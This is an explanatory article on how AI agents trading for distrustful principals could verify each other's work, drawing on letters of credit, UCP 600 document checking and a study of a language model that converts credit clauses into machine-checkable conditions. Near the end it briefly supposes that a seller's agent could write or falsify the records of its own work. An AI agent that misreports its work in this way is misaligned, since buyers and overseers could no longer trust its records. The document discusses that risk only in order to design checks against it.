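# Verifying performance between AI agents acting for mutually distrustful parties

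## Trade between strangers and how a letter of credit works

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that negotiates, buys, sells or does work with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. Two agents can agree on a deal in seconds even when their principals have never met, are subject to different courts and have no particular reason to trust each other. Before the buyer's payment becomes final, someone has to decide whether the seller did the promised work.

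Performing a contract means doing what it promised, which is separate from producing evidence of having done so. A seller can hold a signed receipt for work it never did, or do good work and have no evidence of it. Merchants faced this problem long before software existed, and one of their main remedies in overseas trade is the letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents documents that match stated terms. The bank decides whether to pay by checking the documents, without inspecting the goods.

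### What agents buy from one another

So far agents mostly buy small digital services. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports findings from the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis that developers give their agents budgets for computing power, live web data and code tools, and the agents spend the money without a person approving each purchase. The payments Chainalysis counted use x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests a resource from a web server, the server replies with a price, and the agent signs a transfer of stablecoins (digital money pegged to the dollar). An intermediary called a facilitator then puts the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network's fee. By the third quarter of 2026, Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, had carried more than 138 million of these payments, over 87%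 of them for under ten cents.

That total is a poor guide to how much agents actually trade. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop, and another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. Independent trade lies between that figure and $20.3 million, and the range cannot be narrowed using the blockchain record. Because the facilitator pays the fee, anyone can inflate their apparent activity almost for free.

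In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) screened out self-payments and other odd flows on three blockchains and estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million of likely commerce. The estimate may be too low, because it treats a payer that repeatedly buys one service at one price as an ordinary script, and many agents may buy that way. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in a 30-day sample collected in August 2026. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of about 5.5 cents each.

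Payment companies are preparing for agents to commission whole jobs from one another. Mastercard launched a service for payments between agents in June 2026. Its example, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), is a merchant's agent that sets up a shop's web presence by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. The same month, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payment themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

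For example, a buyer's agent might order 10,000 labelled product images from a seller's agent for $4,000. The set is worth $6,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $2,500 to make, but neither agent needs to know the other side's figure. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), which describes a simulated market for testing such agents, starts from a similar case in which a shopper will pay at most $100 for a grinder, the seller will take no less than $90, and both limits stay private.

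### Who moves first

If both sides keep the bargain, the seller earns $1,500 and the buyer gains $2,000. But each side gains more by taking what the other hands over and giving nothing in return.

| What happens | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers, buyer pays | +$1,500 | +$2,000 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers nothing | +$4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | −$2,500 | +$6,000 |
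| No deal | 0 | 0 |

If the buyer pays the $4,000 first, the seller can spend $2,500 on making the images and keep $1,500, or it can make nothing and keep all $4,000. If the seller delivers first, the buyer gains $2,000 by paying and $6,000 by not paying. Each party can work this out beforehand. If each expects the other to default, neither will go first, and a deal worth $3,500 to the two of them together never happens.

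These figures assume a single deal, no court worth going to and no reputation to lose. If those assumptions are relaxed a little, one party may trust the other enough to go first, but the trust required is high for a counterparty it has just met on a marketplace. A buyer that pays first and believes the seller will deliver with probability *p* expects 6,000*p* − 4,000 dollars, which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. A seller that works first and believes the buyer will pay with probability *q* expects 4,000*q* − 2,500 dollars, so it needs *q* above 62.5%.

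Splitting the price in half doesn't solve the problem either. If the buyer pays $2,000 in advance and $2,000 on delivery, the seller makes $2,000 by stopping after the advance but only $1,500 by finishing the job. If the seller does deliver the images, the buyer can still save $2,000 by withholding the second payment.

For very small purchases between agents, the buyer pays first. Jin and colleagues studied how software projects in this field repair payment failures, and found that they block the service until the payment has settled. This is tolerable at ten cents a call, since a cheated buyer loses ten cents and can stop calling, but much less so for a $4,000 purchase, which the buyer may have no way to reverse. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* points out that the usual rules for reversing a card payment are built for payments made at human speed, with one clear order to dispute,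 and that there is no established way to reverse a payment that went wrong when agents pay other agents in chains, thousands of times an hour.

### From Florentine networks to bank credits

For a long time, merchants protected themselves by dealing with people they already knew. *International Trade Finance from the Origins to the Present* (Accominotti and Ugolini, 2018) describes how European merchants, until the thirteenth century, funded each trading mission through a one-off partnership among fellow citizens. Italian companies, most of them Tuscan, then built standing networks of correspondents abroad. The bill of exchange, a written order from one party to another to pay a given sum on a given date, appeared within these networks.

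One such transaction, from 1399–1400, involved four Florentines. A merchant in Bruges was exporting Flemish goods to Catalonia and wanted cash before his importer paid, so he wrote a bill ordering the importer to pay and sold it to a banker in Bruges. The banker sent the bill to his correspondent in Barcelona, who presented it to the importer on the due date, collected the money and credited the banker's account. The banker was presumably willing to do this because he had his own man in Barcelona and everyone involved belonged to the same small community. The arrangement offered little to outsiders. The banker also could not resell the bill, so he had to finance the trade from his own capital until the bill fell due.

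At Antwerp's fairs in the first half of the sixteenth century, the big network companies met English and Hanseatic traders who had no such organisation and needed to turn sale proceeds into new merchandise quickly. These traders pressed the city to recognise negotiability, the principle that whoever holds a credit instrument has the legal protection that once belonged only to the original creditor. Charles V's decrees of 1537 established the principle in the Low Countries, and in the following decades merchants extended endorsement, the practice of signing a claim over to a new holder, to bills of exchange. People could now buy claims on strangers with legal protection. By the nineteenth century, investors of every kind were buying bills drawn on London, which financed a substantial share of the world's trade.

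Negotiability made debts easy to pass on, but it did not show whether the cargo behind a debt existed, and a legal right against a bankrupt is still worth very little. A letter of credit partly solves both problems by replacing the buyer's promise with a bank's and tying that promise to documents about the shipment. Letters of credit in some form are very old, but the International Chamber of Commerce published the first common rules for them only in 1933. The current rules, UCP 600, have been in force since July 2007. London's central market had broken up long before then, and, as Accominotti and Ugolini describe, local banks in the exporter's and importer's countries now issue trade finance.

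### One letter of credit from application to release

Suppose an importer in Hamburg wants to buy coffee from an exporter in Santos for $400,000. The coffee is worth $600,000 to the importer, and it costs the exporter $250,000 to buy, pack and ship. These figures are each a hundred times those in the image order.

The two firms sign a sales contract under which the importer will pay by letter of credit. The importer (the "applicant") then applies to its own bank for the letter and lists the documents that the exporter must produce. The bank considers whether the importer can repay, and typically asks for collateral and a fee, often a percentage of the amount. At this point the exporter has risked almost nothing. The importer has tied up collateral, and the bank is about to commit $400,000 on behalf of a customer that could go bankrupt.

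If the bank agrees, it becomes the issuer, and the exporter becomes the beneficiary of the credit. The credit sets out the amount, the required documents, the last date for shipment, the time allowed afterwards to present the documents, and an expiry date. Under UCP 600 it is irrevocable, so the importer and the issuer cannot cancel or change it without the exporter's consent. An importer that regrets the deal, or that never meant to pay, can therefore no longer stop payment by itself.

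A firm in Santos may know as little about a Hamburg bank as about a Hamburg coffee importer, so an advising bank, usually one in the exporter's country, passes the credit on. If the exporter still doubts the issuing bank, it can have a second bank add its own promise to pay, at extra cost. *International Trade and Letters of Credit* describes this step, called confirmation, as a way for the exporter to eliminate the risk that the importer's bank defaults. The exporter should also check the credit carefully against the sales contract, because if it cannot meet the shipment date or obtain one of the listed documents, it has to ask for an amendment before it spends anything.

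Then it ships, and for the first time has real money at stake: the $250,000 that the coffee cost. Whether it gets paid now depends on the solvency of a bank and on its own ability to produce the right papers in time. The carrier loads the coffee and gives the exporter a bill of lading, a document that is at once a receipt for the goods, evidence of the contract of carriage and a means of claiming the goods at the other end. The carrier should release the coffee in Hamburg only to someone who surrenders an original bill. Whoever holds that piece of paper therefore controls the cargo while the cargo is still at sea, and can hand over control in a bank office thousands of miles from the ship. (The image order has nothing quite like this. A buyer that has received the files can keep copies of them, whatever it later gives back.)

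The exporter adds the other documents to make up its presentation, the set that it hands to the bank to claim payment. A typical presentation contains:

- an invoice and a packing list
- the bill of lading
- an insurance policy or certificate
- a certificate of origin
- an inspection certificate from a neutral third party, if the importer asked for one
- a bill of exchange, the old Florentine instrument, now usually drawn on a bank

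The exporter takes these documents to the nominated bank, where the credit entitles it to claim payment. This is often the bank that advised or confirmed the credit. The bank compares the documents with the credit's terms. If they match and the credit is payable at sight, the exporter receives its $400,000, for a profit of $150,000. A discrepancy is a point on which the documents don't meet the terms. If there is one, the exporter has already shipped its coffee but the bank's promise no longer protects it, unless it can correct the documents before the deadline or the importer agrees to accept them as they are.

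The nominated bank sends the documents to the issuer in Hamburg for repayment. It risks not being repaid, because the issuer examines the same documents and can refuse to reimburse a payment made against ones that do not comply with the letter of credit. Once the issuer has repaid the nominated bank, it has spent $400,000, but it controls the coffee because it holds the bill of lading. It gives the bill to the importer when the importer pays or when the two have agreed on later payment. If the importer fails before then, the issuer can sell the coffee and draw on the collateral, and it loses whatever those do not cover.

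Finally, the importer surrenders the bill of lading to the carrier and collects the coffee. This is its first chance to open the bags. If the beans are poor, it has a claim against the exporter under the sales contract, possibly in a Brazilian court, but it cannot get the money back from the bank.

A letter of credit changes the incentives of a bare sale. An exporter that ships nothing has no bill of lading and receives nothing, whereas it gains $150,000 by performing. An importer that refuses to pay its bank does not get the coffee. Nobody has to trust a stranger with $400,000, because the exporter can claim from a bank near home, the banks deal with each other, and the issuer deals with a customer whose accounts it can inspect. But these protections depend on the exporter being unable to get the documents without shipping the coffee. An exporter that can forge a convincing bill of lading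 can again gain roughly $400,000 by cheating, compared with $150,000 for honest work.

### Other ways to pay, and how common letters of credit are

Most exporters do not use letters of credit. Under prepayment, the importer pays first and bears the risk that nothing arrives. On open account, the exporter ships first and the importer pays after receiving the goods. The exporter can insure itself against non-payment, but such insurance is often very costly, or unavailable for high-risk destinations, according to a World Economic Forum article (2014). Documentary collection is closer to a letter of credit, because the importer's bank releases the shipping documents only when the importer pays. A collection costs much less than a letter of credit because no bank guarantees that the importer will pay. If the importer changes its mind, it loses its claim to the cargo, but the exporter is left with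 a shipload of coffee in a foreign port.

Firms seem to move between these terms as they get to know each other. In *International Trade Finance and Learning Dynamics*, Kohn, Luttini and colleagues found that new Chilean exporters first demand cash in advance, then increasingly offer credit as the relationship matures.

Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr (2017), in *International trade, risk and the role of banks*, estimated that letters of credit and documentary collections together settled 15% of world exports, or $2.5 trillion. TXF's *The global role of trade finance* (2016), an article on data from the bank messaging network SWIFT, put letters of credit alone at 12.5% of world trade. These figures are old, since the *Trade Finance dataset* that Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr (2017) released with their study covers 2013. More recently, de Nicola, Ragoussis and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility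 package for Trade Finance Use By Heterogeneous Firms*, gave a figure of "more than 10 percent of global trade", with a larger role in low- and middle-income economies.

The US share was smaller to begin with and has fallen. Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr (2026), in *Trade Finance Activities of U.S. Banks*, report that letters of credit covered about 7.6% of American exports in 2013, or about $43 billion a quarter, and estimate only $15–25 billion a quarter for 2024. They suggest that stricter anti-money-laundering rules have made the business more expensive, that banks have cut back the cross-border relationships it depends on, and that more trade now takes place within multinational groups, where the parties have less to fear from each other. Global Trade Review's *The return of the letter of credit* reports a revival since 2024, amid geopolitical trouble.

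The World Bank's *Why trade finance is really about firms* summarises customs and census records for Vietnamese firms from 2016 to 2022. In those records, the characteristics of the firm explained two to seven times as much of the variation in the use of letters of credit as the goods or the destination did. Importers with long experience can learn to vet foreign partners and enforce agreements informally, which reduces their need for a bank. Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr likewise note that letters of credit are still important for starting new trade relationships.

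## Documentary compliance: deciding payment by reading documents

When the exporter in Santos submits its documents, an examiner at the bank decides whether it gets its $400,000. The examiner follows the International Chamber of Commerce's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (UCP 600, 2007). Under Article 14, the bank must decide from the documents alone whether they "appear on their face" to comply with the credit, the rules and standard banking practice. The examiner compares the documents with the credit and with each other. If the credit calls for an inspector's certificate that the beans are of a certain grade, a certificate with those words is enough, even if the beans are of another grade or the certificate is false.

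### Five days and a single notice

Each examining bank has at most five banking days after the day of presentation to examine the documents. If the exporter presents them on a Monday and there are no holidays, the bank's time runs out at the close of the following Monday. The exporter must normally present the documents within 21 calendar days after shipment, and never later than the credit's expiry date.

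Under Article 16, a bank that decides to refuse must send the presenter a single notice stating that it is refusing, listing each discrepancy it relies on, and explaining what it is doing with the documents, such as holding them or sending them back. An issuing or confirming bank that fails to do this in time can no longer claim that the documents don't comply, and one that does give notice in time loses any objection it left out. If the Hamburg bank refuses because the insurance certificate is dated too late, and notices a week afterwards that the bill of lading names the wrong port, it cannot add the port to its list.

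This rule stops an importer that regrets the deal from having its bank raise one objection at a time until the credit expires. The exporter learns of all the objections together, so it can correct the documents and present them again if there is time. The issuer may also ask the importer to waive the discrepancies, but it doesn't have to, and asking doesn't extend the five days.

American law is similar. Under section 5-108 of the Uniform Commercial Code (U.C.C., 1995), a model law that American states have adopted, the issuer has a reasonable time to respond, up to seven business days after it receives the documents. It loses any objection it does not list in a timely notice, except fraud, forgery or the expiry of the credit before presentation.

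Both sets of rules also remove conditions that an examiner could not check by reading. If the importer writes "beans from this year's harvest" into the credit but names no document to prove it, the bank must ignore the condition. However, the ICC's companion guide for examiners, *International Standard Banking Practice*, adds that none of the required documents may contradict the condition. An invoice for last year's beans would be discrepant, while an invoice that leaves out the year would pass.

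Vague requests for documents are nearly as weak. If the importer asks for an inspection certificate without specifying who must issue it or what it must contain, the bank will accept any document that appears to serve that purpose, including one the exporter wrote. Asking for an "independent" inspector rules out only the exporter. An importer that wants a particular laboratory to grade the beans has to name it.

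### Exact matches and conflicting data

Under the U.C.C., a presentation must appear "strictly to comply" with the credit, but this does not mean that every word must match. The standard practice of banks determines how strict the examination is, and in a dispute the court decides what that practice was. The ICC Banking Commission's *Technical Advisory Briefing No. 3* (2022) notes that the term "strict compliance" appears nowhere in UCP 600, although many people believe that UCP 600 requires it.

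Under the looser test in Article 14(d), data in a document need not be identical to data in the credit or in the other documents, but must not conflict with them. The previous rules, UCP 500, used the word "inconsistent", which banks often relied on to refuse documents over typing and grammar mistakes. The ICC Banking Commission's *Technical Advisory Briefing No. 12* (2024) illustrates the newer test with a credit for 750 green hats that allows partial shipments. The invoice is for 500 green hats, the certificate of origin mentions "green hats", and the bill of lading just "hats". The three descriptions differ but do not conflict, so the presentation complies. If the bill of lading had shown red hats, or the certificate 499 green hats, the bank could have refused the presentation.

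Misspellings are treated the same way. According to the ICC's guide, "mashine" for "machine" is harmless because the meaning is still clear, but "model 123" for "model 321" is a conflict. A program that compared the text character by character would reject both. A misspelt company name is harder to judge than either, because a name has no meaning that would show what was intended. The guide's examples all concern goods, so the examiner has to judge whether the documents might be about a different firm.

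Added remarks also cause trouble. In one case that reached the ICC Banking Commission (2025), a credit asked for "one copy of surrendered B/L", meaning a bill of lading that the shipper has given back to the carrier so that the goods can go to the buyer without it. The seller presented three original bills. They had no "surrendered" stamp, but someone had added "Original Bill Surrendered at Origin" below the description of the goods. The bank refused them. A program that searched for the word "surrendered" would have accepted the bills, while one that checked for a stamp would have rejected them.

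### Why a test that most sellers fail is still in use

The ICC Banking Commission's 2022 briefing estimated that banks worldwide refuse 65–80% of presentations the first time. Some measured rates are lower. Meral, in *International Transport Rules*, found discrepancies in 53% of export presentations and 30% of import presentations, using 2018 bank-message data from a Turkish banking group. An Australian study of exporters to South-East Asia, in an ICC-published article, found discrepancy rates of 25% or less in nearly three-quarters of transactions.

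The most common faults include missed deadlines, missing documents, conflicting data and wrong ports. Some refusals are invalid because the examiner misunderstood the rules or the credit was ambiguous. Banks charge a fee for handling a presentation that contains discrepancies, and the ICC Banking Commission acknowledged complaints that some banks now rely on this income.

Ronald Mann's *The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions* (2000) is the best-known study of what happens next. In the summer of 1999, Mann visited five banks in the United States, two regional and three with worldwide operations, and collected data on 100 transactions at each, half imports and half exports. The documents conformed to the credit in only 27% of the 500 transactions. In all but one of the other approximately 365, the buyer waived the discrepancies and paid in full.

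A seller with discrepant documents has no absolute right to payment, which is a problem for the usual account of letters of credit, in which sellers ship because they have that right. Mann put the banks' total fees at roughly a quarter of one percent, or $1,000 on the coffee, and asked why anyone would pay that for a guarantee whose conditions sellers usually fail to meet.

His answer was that the letter of credit is mainly a "verification institution". A bank knows its customer better than a foreign seller does, so by agreeing to issue the credit, it signals that the buyer will not withhold payment without good reason. In some countries the credit also assures the government that the sale is real and not a way to evade currency controls or money-laundering laws.

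Three law professors replied to Mann in the same issue of the *Michigan Law Review*, and none was fully persuaded. Gillette (2000), in *Letters of Credit as Signals*, pointed out that once the bank has promised to pay, the seller hardly needs to care whether the buyer is reliable. Gillette also thought the discrepancy rate might reflect the banks' caution. Mann had used the banks' records of discrepancies, and in a close case a bank is safer calling a document discrepant and letting its customer waive the discrepancy than paying and facing a complaint. Mann disagreed, arguing that bankers don't want a reputation for pettiness, but he had interviewed only bankers, who could be expected to speak well of a product they sell.

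Katz (2000), in *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*, objected that relying on a bank's reputation is expensive. Suppose a bank issues a $1 million credit and only its reputation makes it pay. Defaulting must then cost it at least $1 million in future profits. If the bank issues 1,000 such credits a year, one default would lose it 5% of that business, and the discount rate is 10%, it needs $2,000 of extra profit on every credit (5% of 1,000 credits at $2,000 each is $100,000 a year, which is worth $1 million today). That would be most of a $2,500 fee. Going to court is cheaper. Even if one credit in 50 led to a $50,000 lawsuit, the average cost would be $1,000 per credit. Parties who wanted only a signal that the buyer is creditworthy could therefore strengthen it cheaply by writing conditions that sellers can easily meet, which would make the bank's promise legally binding, but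 they write strict conditions instead.

Katz argues that strict terms also give the buyer leverage over the seller. Before payment, the buyer usually has some idea from correspondence or market gossip whether the seller has done its job, though this information would never stand up in court. If all seems well, the buyer waives the discrepancies, so an honest seller does not need perfect paperwork. If the buyer suspects a problem, it insists on the terms, and the seller must either produce perfect documents at some expense or go to court. The bank discourages the buyer from using a typing error as an excuse not to pay for good work.

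The errors may also have a more mundane cause. *Reconciling the Old Theory and the New Evidence* (Corré, 2000) notes that the employee who assembles the documents probably had no part in negotiating the credit, and that a firm may find it cheaper to send everyone its standard set than to look up what each credit requires. The buyer still owes the price under the sales contract, so it often gains little by refusing to waive the errors.

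Mann's data fit all of these accounts reasonably well. According to Katz's summary, almost 60% of the defects were technical and 28% were substantive, and more than half of the substantive ones were late or short shipments. One would expect this if most sellers had done the work and most buyers knew it. But the data came only from bank files, so they cannot show what buyers and sellers thought they were paying for.

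Agents should be wary of copying this habit of setting strict terms and readily waiving them. Software can fill in a form perfectly with almost no effort, so requiring perfect paperwork would no longer be a burden mainly for sellers with something to hide. Waiver also depends partly on the two sides expecting to meet again. Corré predicted that buyers would insist on strict terms more often as the value of future dealings approached zero, and that value is normally close to zero for two agents that have just met on a marketplace. A seller's agent in that position would be unwise to accept any condition assuming the buyer will waive it. The two sides are better off writing only conditions they would enforce.

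### Turning a clause into conditions

Global Trade Review's *Banking Commission to focus on education after vote against rulebook revision* reports that vendors of AI tools already claim their platforms can learn UCP 600 and make the judgments trade specialists make now. *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model does this work on 345 real cases from one institution. It covered only the requirements for bills of lading and commercial invoices, and scored each requirement separately as well as the final decision.

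Their method splits the job in two. A language model reads the clause and rewrites it as small conditions, each consisting of a document, a field, one of six operators and, where necessary, an expected value. An ordinary program, the verifier, then looks up the fields and computes the results, so the same conditions and the same documents always produce the same answer. The operators test whether a field equals a value, contains a phrase, exists, is at most some number or date (LTE), is at least some number or date (GTE), or is empty (NEGATION). Written this way, a clause about the coffee shipment could become five conditions:

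| Requirement in the coffee credit | Condition |
|---|---|
| The carrier is to notify the importer | `BL.notify_party EQUALS $LC_APPLICANT` |
| The coffee is on board by 31 March | `BL.on_board_date LTE 2027-03-31` |
| The exporter has paid the freight | `BL.freight_terms CONTAINS "FREIGHT PREPAID"` |
| The invoice names the country where the coffee was grown | `IV.country_of_origin EXISTS true` |
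| The exporter has signed the invoice | `IV.signed EXISTS true` |

BL is the bill of lading and IV is the invoice. The verifier replaces `$LC_APPLICANT` with the buyer's name from the credit. Before comparing two values, it standardizes both, for example by changing "Co., Ltd." to "Company Limited", so that harmless differences in style don't cause a mismatch. The presentation passes only if it meets every requirement. Where the credit offers alternatives, such as notifying either of two firms, the verifier accepts either.

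Credits are confidential, so the researchers wanted a model that a bank could run on its own machines. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 2,000 files of made-up clauses paired with the correct conditions. For comparison, they set up the same model as an agent that had a tool for looking up fields but no verifier, and had to decide for itself what to check. Three staff members experienced in trade finance had written out the correct conditions by hand and judged each one. The researchers also ran these conditions through the verifier.

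| Method | Requirements verified correctly | Discrepancies found, out of 86 | Correct final decisions | Cases examined completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | none | 0 | 81.4% | 0% |
| Tool-using agent | 54.2% | 28 | 26.4% | 0% |
| Trained model and verifier | 82.4% | 39 | 57.1% | 47.0% |
| Handwritten conditions and verifier | 93.5% | 49 | 78.8% | 67.5% |

The first row shows why accuracy can be misleading. Of the 345 cases, 281 were compliant on the points tested, so a rule that approves everything is right 81% of the time but lets through all 64 discrepant presentations. The 82% figure can mislead in a similar way. Because 97% of the requirements in the test were satisfied, a system that marked every requirement as satisfied would have scored 97%. The trained model gave 794 more correct answers than the agent, and 783 of these came from correctly passing satisfied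 requirements. On discrepancies, the model was right 39 times and the agent 28.

A right decision can also rest on the wrong grounds. The trained model correctly refused 48 of the 64 discrepant presentations, but in at least nine of them it had found none of the real discrepancies and refused because of some other failed check. In those cases, the bank's notice would list an invalid objection and omit the real discrepancies, and under Article 16 the bank could not add them later.

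A much larger model might well write better conditions or make a better agent than the small one tested, but it would not remove the errors in the last row, where people had written the conditions and the verifier still missed 37 of the 86 discrepancies. Two outside experts reviewed every disagreement between the verifier and the human judgments and found no mistakes in the judgments. The errors came from how the verifier compares data. It missed discrepancies because its "contains" operator passes any text that includes the required phrase, so a bill marked "not freight prepaid" passes a check for "freight prepaid". It also wrongly failed 145 satisfied requirements, often because a document had added harmless data or expressed the same thing differently. Loosening the operators would let more discrepancies through, and tightening them would reject more good documents. Choi and colleagues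 concluded that the verifier needs a way to judge whether data conflict, which is the test in Article 14(d).

The trained model would have rejected 132 of the 281 compliant presentations and accepted 16 of the 64 discrepant ones, so the system cannot run unattended. The researchers recommend sending each rejection to a human examiner, along with the failed conditions and the evidence for them.

That record shows what the system checked but not what it overlooked. The staff had identified 4,871 requirements in the credits, and 378 of these fell outside the system's 38 fields. Grouping the rest gave 3,848 requirements to judge. For 1,031 of those, the evidence was not in the records, often because it would have been on the back of a bill of lading and the bank had collected only the fronts. That left 2,817 to verify, and the trained model produced no matching condition for 238 of them.

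### The image order as conditions

An order between agents can avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to translate it from a banker's prose after the work is done. The two agents can agree on the conditions themselves before the seller starts. Suppose the seller of the 10,000 images must present an invoice and a manifest, which is a file listing every image with its size and label. The order might then look like this:

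| Term of the order | Condition |
|---|---|
| 10,000 images | `MANIFEST.image_count GTE 10000` |
| At least 1,024 pixels wide | `MANIFEST.smallest_width GTE 1024` |
| Every image has a label | `MANIFEST.unlabelled_count LTE 0` |
| Delivery by 15 January | `MANIFEST.delivery_date LTE 2027-01-15` |
| Price of no more than $4,000 | `INVOICE.amount LTE 4000` |
| Invoice made out to the buyer | `INVOICE.customer EQUALS $BUYER` |
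| Labels are accurate | no condition |
| Images suit the buyer's shop-search tool | no condition |

Most of these are numbers or dates, which a program can compare without judging whether two phrases conflict. The last two terms matter most to the buyer, but in a letter of credit they would be conditions without a document, and the bank would ignore them. The seller would therefore earn its $4,000 even if it delivered ten thousand pictures of shoes labeled "teapot".

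The buyer can rescue the term about accuracy in the way an importer would, by asking for another document. It might require a report from a named inspector who has checked the labels on a random sample of 500 images and found at least 490 of them correct:

- `INSPECTION.issuer EQUALS $NAMED_INSPECTOR`
- `INSPECTION.sample_size GTE 500`
- `INSPECTION.correct_labels GTE 490`

The order now has nine conditions, and a program can check all of them in well under a second. However, it checks only records. It reads the number 490 in the report without looking at any images, so the buyer relies on the inspector for accuracy and on the seller's own manifest for almost everything else. For some of these conditions, a program could examine the files directly instead of relying on the manifest.

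Suppose the seller presents a manifest of 9,870 images and everything else is in order. Under a rule like Article 16, the buyer's agent has to refuse within a fixed time, which for software could be minutes, and list every condition that failed. Here only the image count failed, so the seller can add the missing 130 and present again. If the agent also objected to the width of the images but left that off the list, it would lose that objection to that presentation. This makes it harder for a buyer to invent reasons one by one, provided that someone other than the buyer controls the money and applies the rule.

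The reply should also include the terms that nobody checked. For this order, it would report eight conditions passed, one failed, and one term, about the shop-search tool, that had no condition. This count is reliable only if it starts from the full list of terms both agents accepted at the outset. A system that made its own list while reading the order would leave out whatever it overlooked, as the trained model did with those 238 requirements. From the agreed list, the buyer can see before committing $4,000 that it will have to judge for itself whether the images suit its tool.

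## The independence principle: a promise to pay that ignores the underlying deal

The seller of the 10,000 images can meet all nine conditions and still deliver images that the buyer's shop-search tool can't use. A bank that had promised payment on those conditions would still have to pay, even if the buyer objected. Under the independence principle, the bank's duty to pay does not depend on whether the seller performed the underlying contract.

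Under Article 4 of UCP 600, the ICC's rules for letters of credit, a credit is a separate transaction from the sale, and banks are "in no way concerned with or bound by" the sales contract, even if the credit mentions it. Under Article 5, banks deal with documents and not with the "goods, services or performance" behind them. Section 5-103(d) of the U.C.C. likewise makes the issuer's obligations to the seller independent of the "existence, performance, or nonperformance" of the underlying contract. Parties can agree to change most of the U.C.C.'s rules on letters of credit, but not this one.

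The coffee sale involves three relationships. The importer and exporter have a sales contract, the importer and its bank have an agreement about fees and repayment, and the bank has promised to pay the exporter. Article 4 separates that promise from the other two relationships. If the Hamburg importer reports that the beans are mouldy, or goes bankrupt before repaying the bank, the bank still owes the exporter $400,000.

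The official comment reproduced in the D.C. Code's *§ 28:5-103* gives an example in which a bank promises its customer to pay only against a particular company's inspection certificate, but leaves that requirement out of the credit. The bank may then have to pay the seller without the certificate, even though this breaks its promise to the customer. An ordinary guarantor, by contrast, can usually raise whatever defences the debtor has. If the debtor owes nothing because the seller broke the contract, the guarantor often owes nothing either.

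### The bank takes sides, and it can still refuse

"Independent" describes the issuer's promise, not the issuer, which is the importer's bank. The importer chose it, pays its fees and, under the U.C.C., must repay it no later than the day it pays the exporter. If the importer is running out of money, the bank also has its own reason to hope for discrepancies that would let it refuse payment. An escrow service, by contrast, could have no stake in either party but a duty to hear both sides on whether the work was good, so its decision to pay would depend on the underlying deal.

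Independence still lets the bank refuse payment on some grounds besides discrepancies. The ICC's *Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees* (2010), which govern a close relative of the letter of credit, allow only defences that arise between the guarantor and the beneficiary. Under the narrow fraud exception, a bank may also refuse payment on documents that look correct, or a court may stop it. According to Trans-Lex's *Autonomy and strict compliance of letters of credit and bank guarantees* (2022), a commentary from a University of Cologne project, some countries also make exceptions for abuse of rights, and the law on these is still unsettled.

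### Why paying first can be cheaper

The same commentary describes the purpose of these promises as giving the beneficiary the equivalent of cash in hand. It is fairly obvious why an exporter would want that. The case for importers and banks accepting it rests on four premises:

- The payer cannot cheaply judge the goods.
- It can cheaply judge documents.
- People other than the seller, with something to lose, issue the documents that matter most.
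- The buyer can sue a wrongly paid seller afterwards.

If all four hold, it costs less to pay first and argue later than to investigate every sale. Suppose an investigation costs *c* per sale and catches every failure. Without it, a fraction *d* of sales go wrong, and each failure costs the buyer *L* in legal fees plus the fraction *u* of its loss *A* that it never recovers. Paying first is cheaper for the buyer when

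*c* > *d*(*L* + *uA*).

In an invented example, one coffee shipment in a hundred is bad, a bad shipment costs the importer $200,000, and a $50,000 lawsuit recovers half the loss. The right-hand side is 1% of $150,000 (the unrecovered $100,000 plus the cost of the lawsuit), or $1,500. Sampling the beans, testing them and hearing both firms' arguments about what the contract required could easily cost more than that, and would also delay payment.

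Bank clerks in Hamburg aren't trained to judge coffee, and the coffee may still be at sea when they read the documents. Even a bank that employed a taster would have to decide what quality the contract required. Under the U.C.C., an issuer doesn't have to know the customs of any trade but its own.

The payer for an image order can open the files as soon as they arrive, count and measure them with a simple program, and check many of the labels with a vision model. *TessPay* (2026) argues that x402's "pay-first, then response" model does not suit expensive purchases, and proposes locking the money until records of the work prove that the agent did it. Other purchases are harder to judge. In one example from *RAILS* (2026), a hired legal agent drafts a supply contract, and someone signs it before anyone notices that it waives an indemnity. Finding that mistake may take as much legal skill as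 avoiding it.

The low fees that Mann reported suggest that examining documents is fairly inexpensive, though the high refusal rates suggest that it is not easy. Choi and colleagues add that a bank that skips one of the requirements can approve a compliant presentation without having established that it complies. Agents that agree on machine-readable conditions beforehand can examine documents at almost no cost. But software can also write documents at almost no cost, so inexpensive examination is worth little unless a reliable party issued the documents.

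An exporter writes its own invoice but needs a carrier to sign the bill of lading, and a carrier that signs for coffee it never loaded risks a claim from whoever holds the bill. A seller's agent may write every record of its own work. *Notarized Agents* (2026) objects that code that misbehaves can also falsify its records. It proposes that the services receiving an agent's actions sign the receipts, using keys the agent never holds. A storage company might sign for the number and size of the image files it received, much as a carrier signs for bags of coffee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would have each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions. This commits the participant to the record but doesn't prove that the actions took place.

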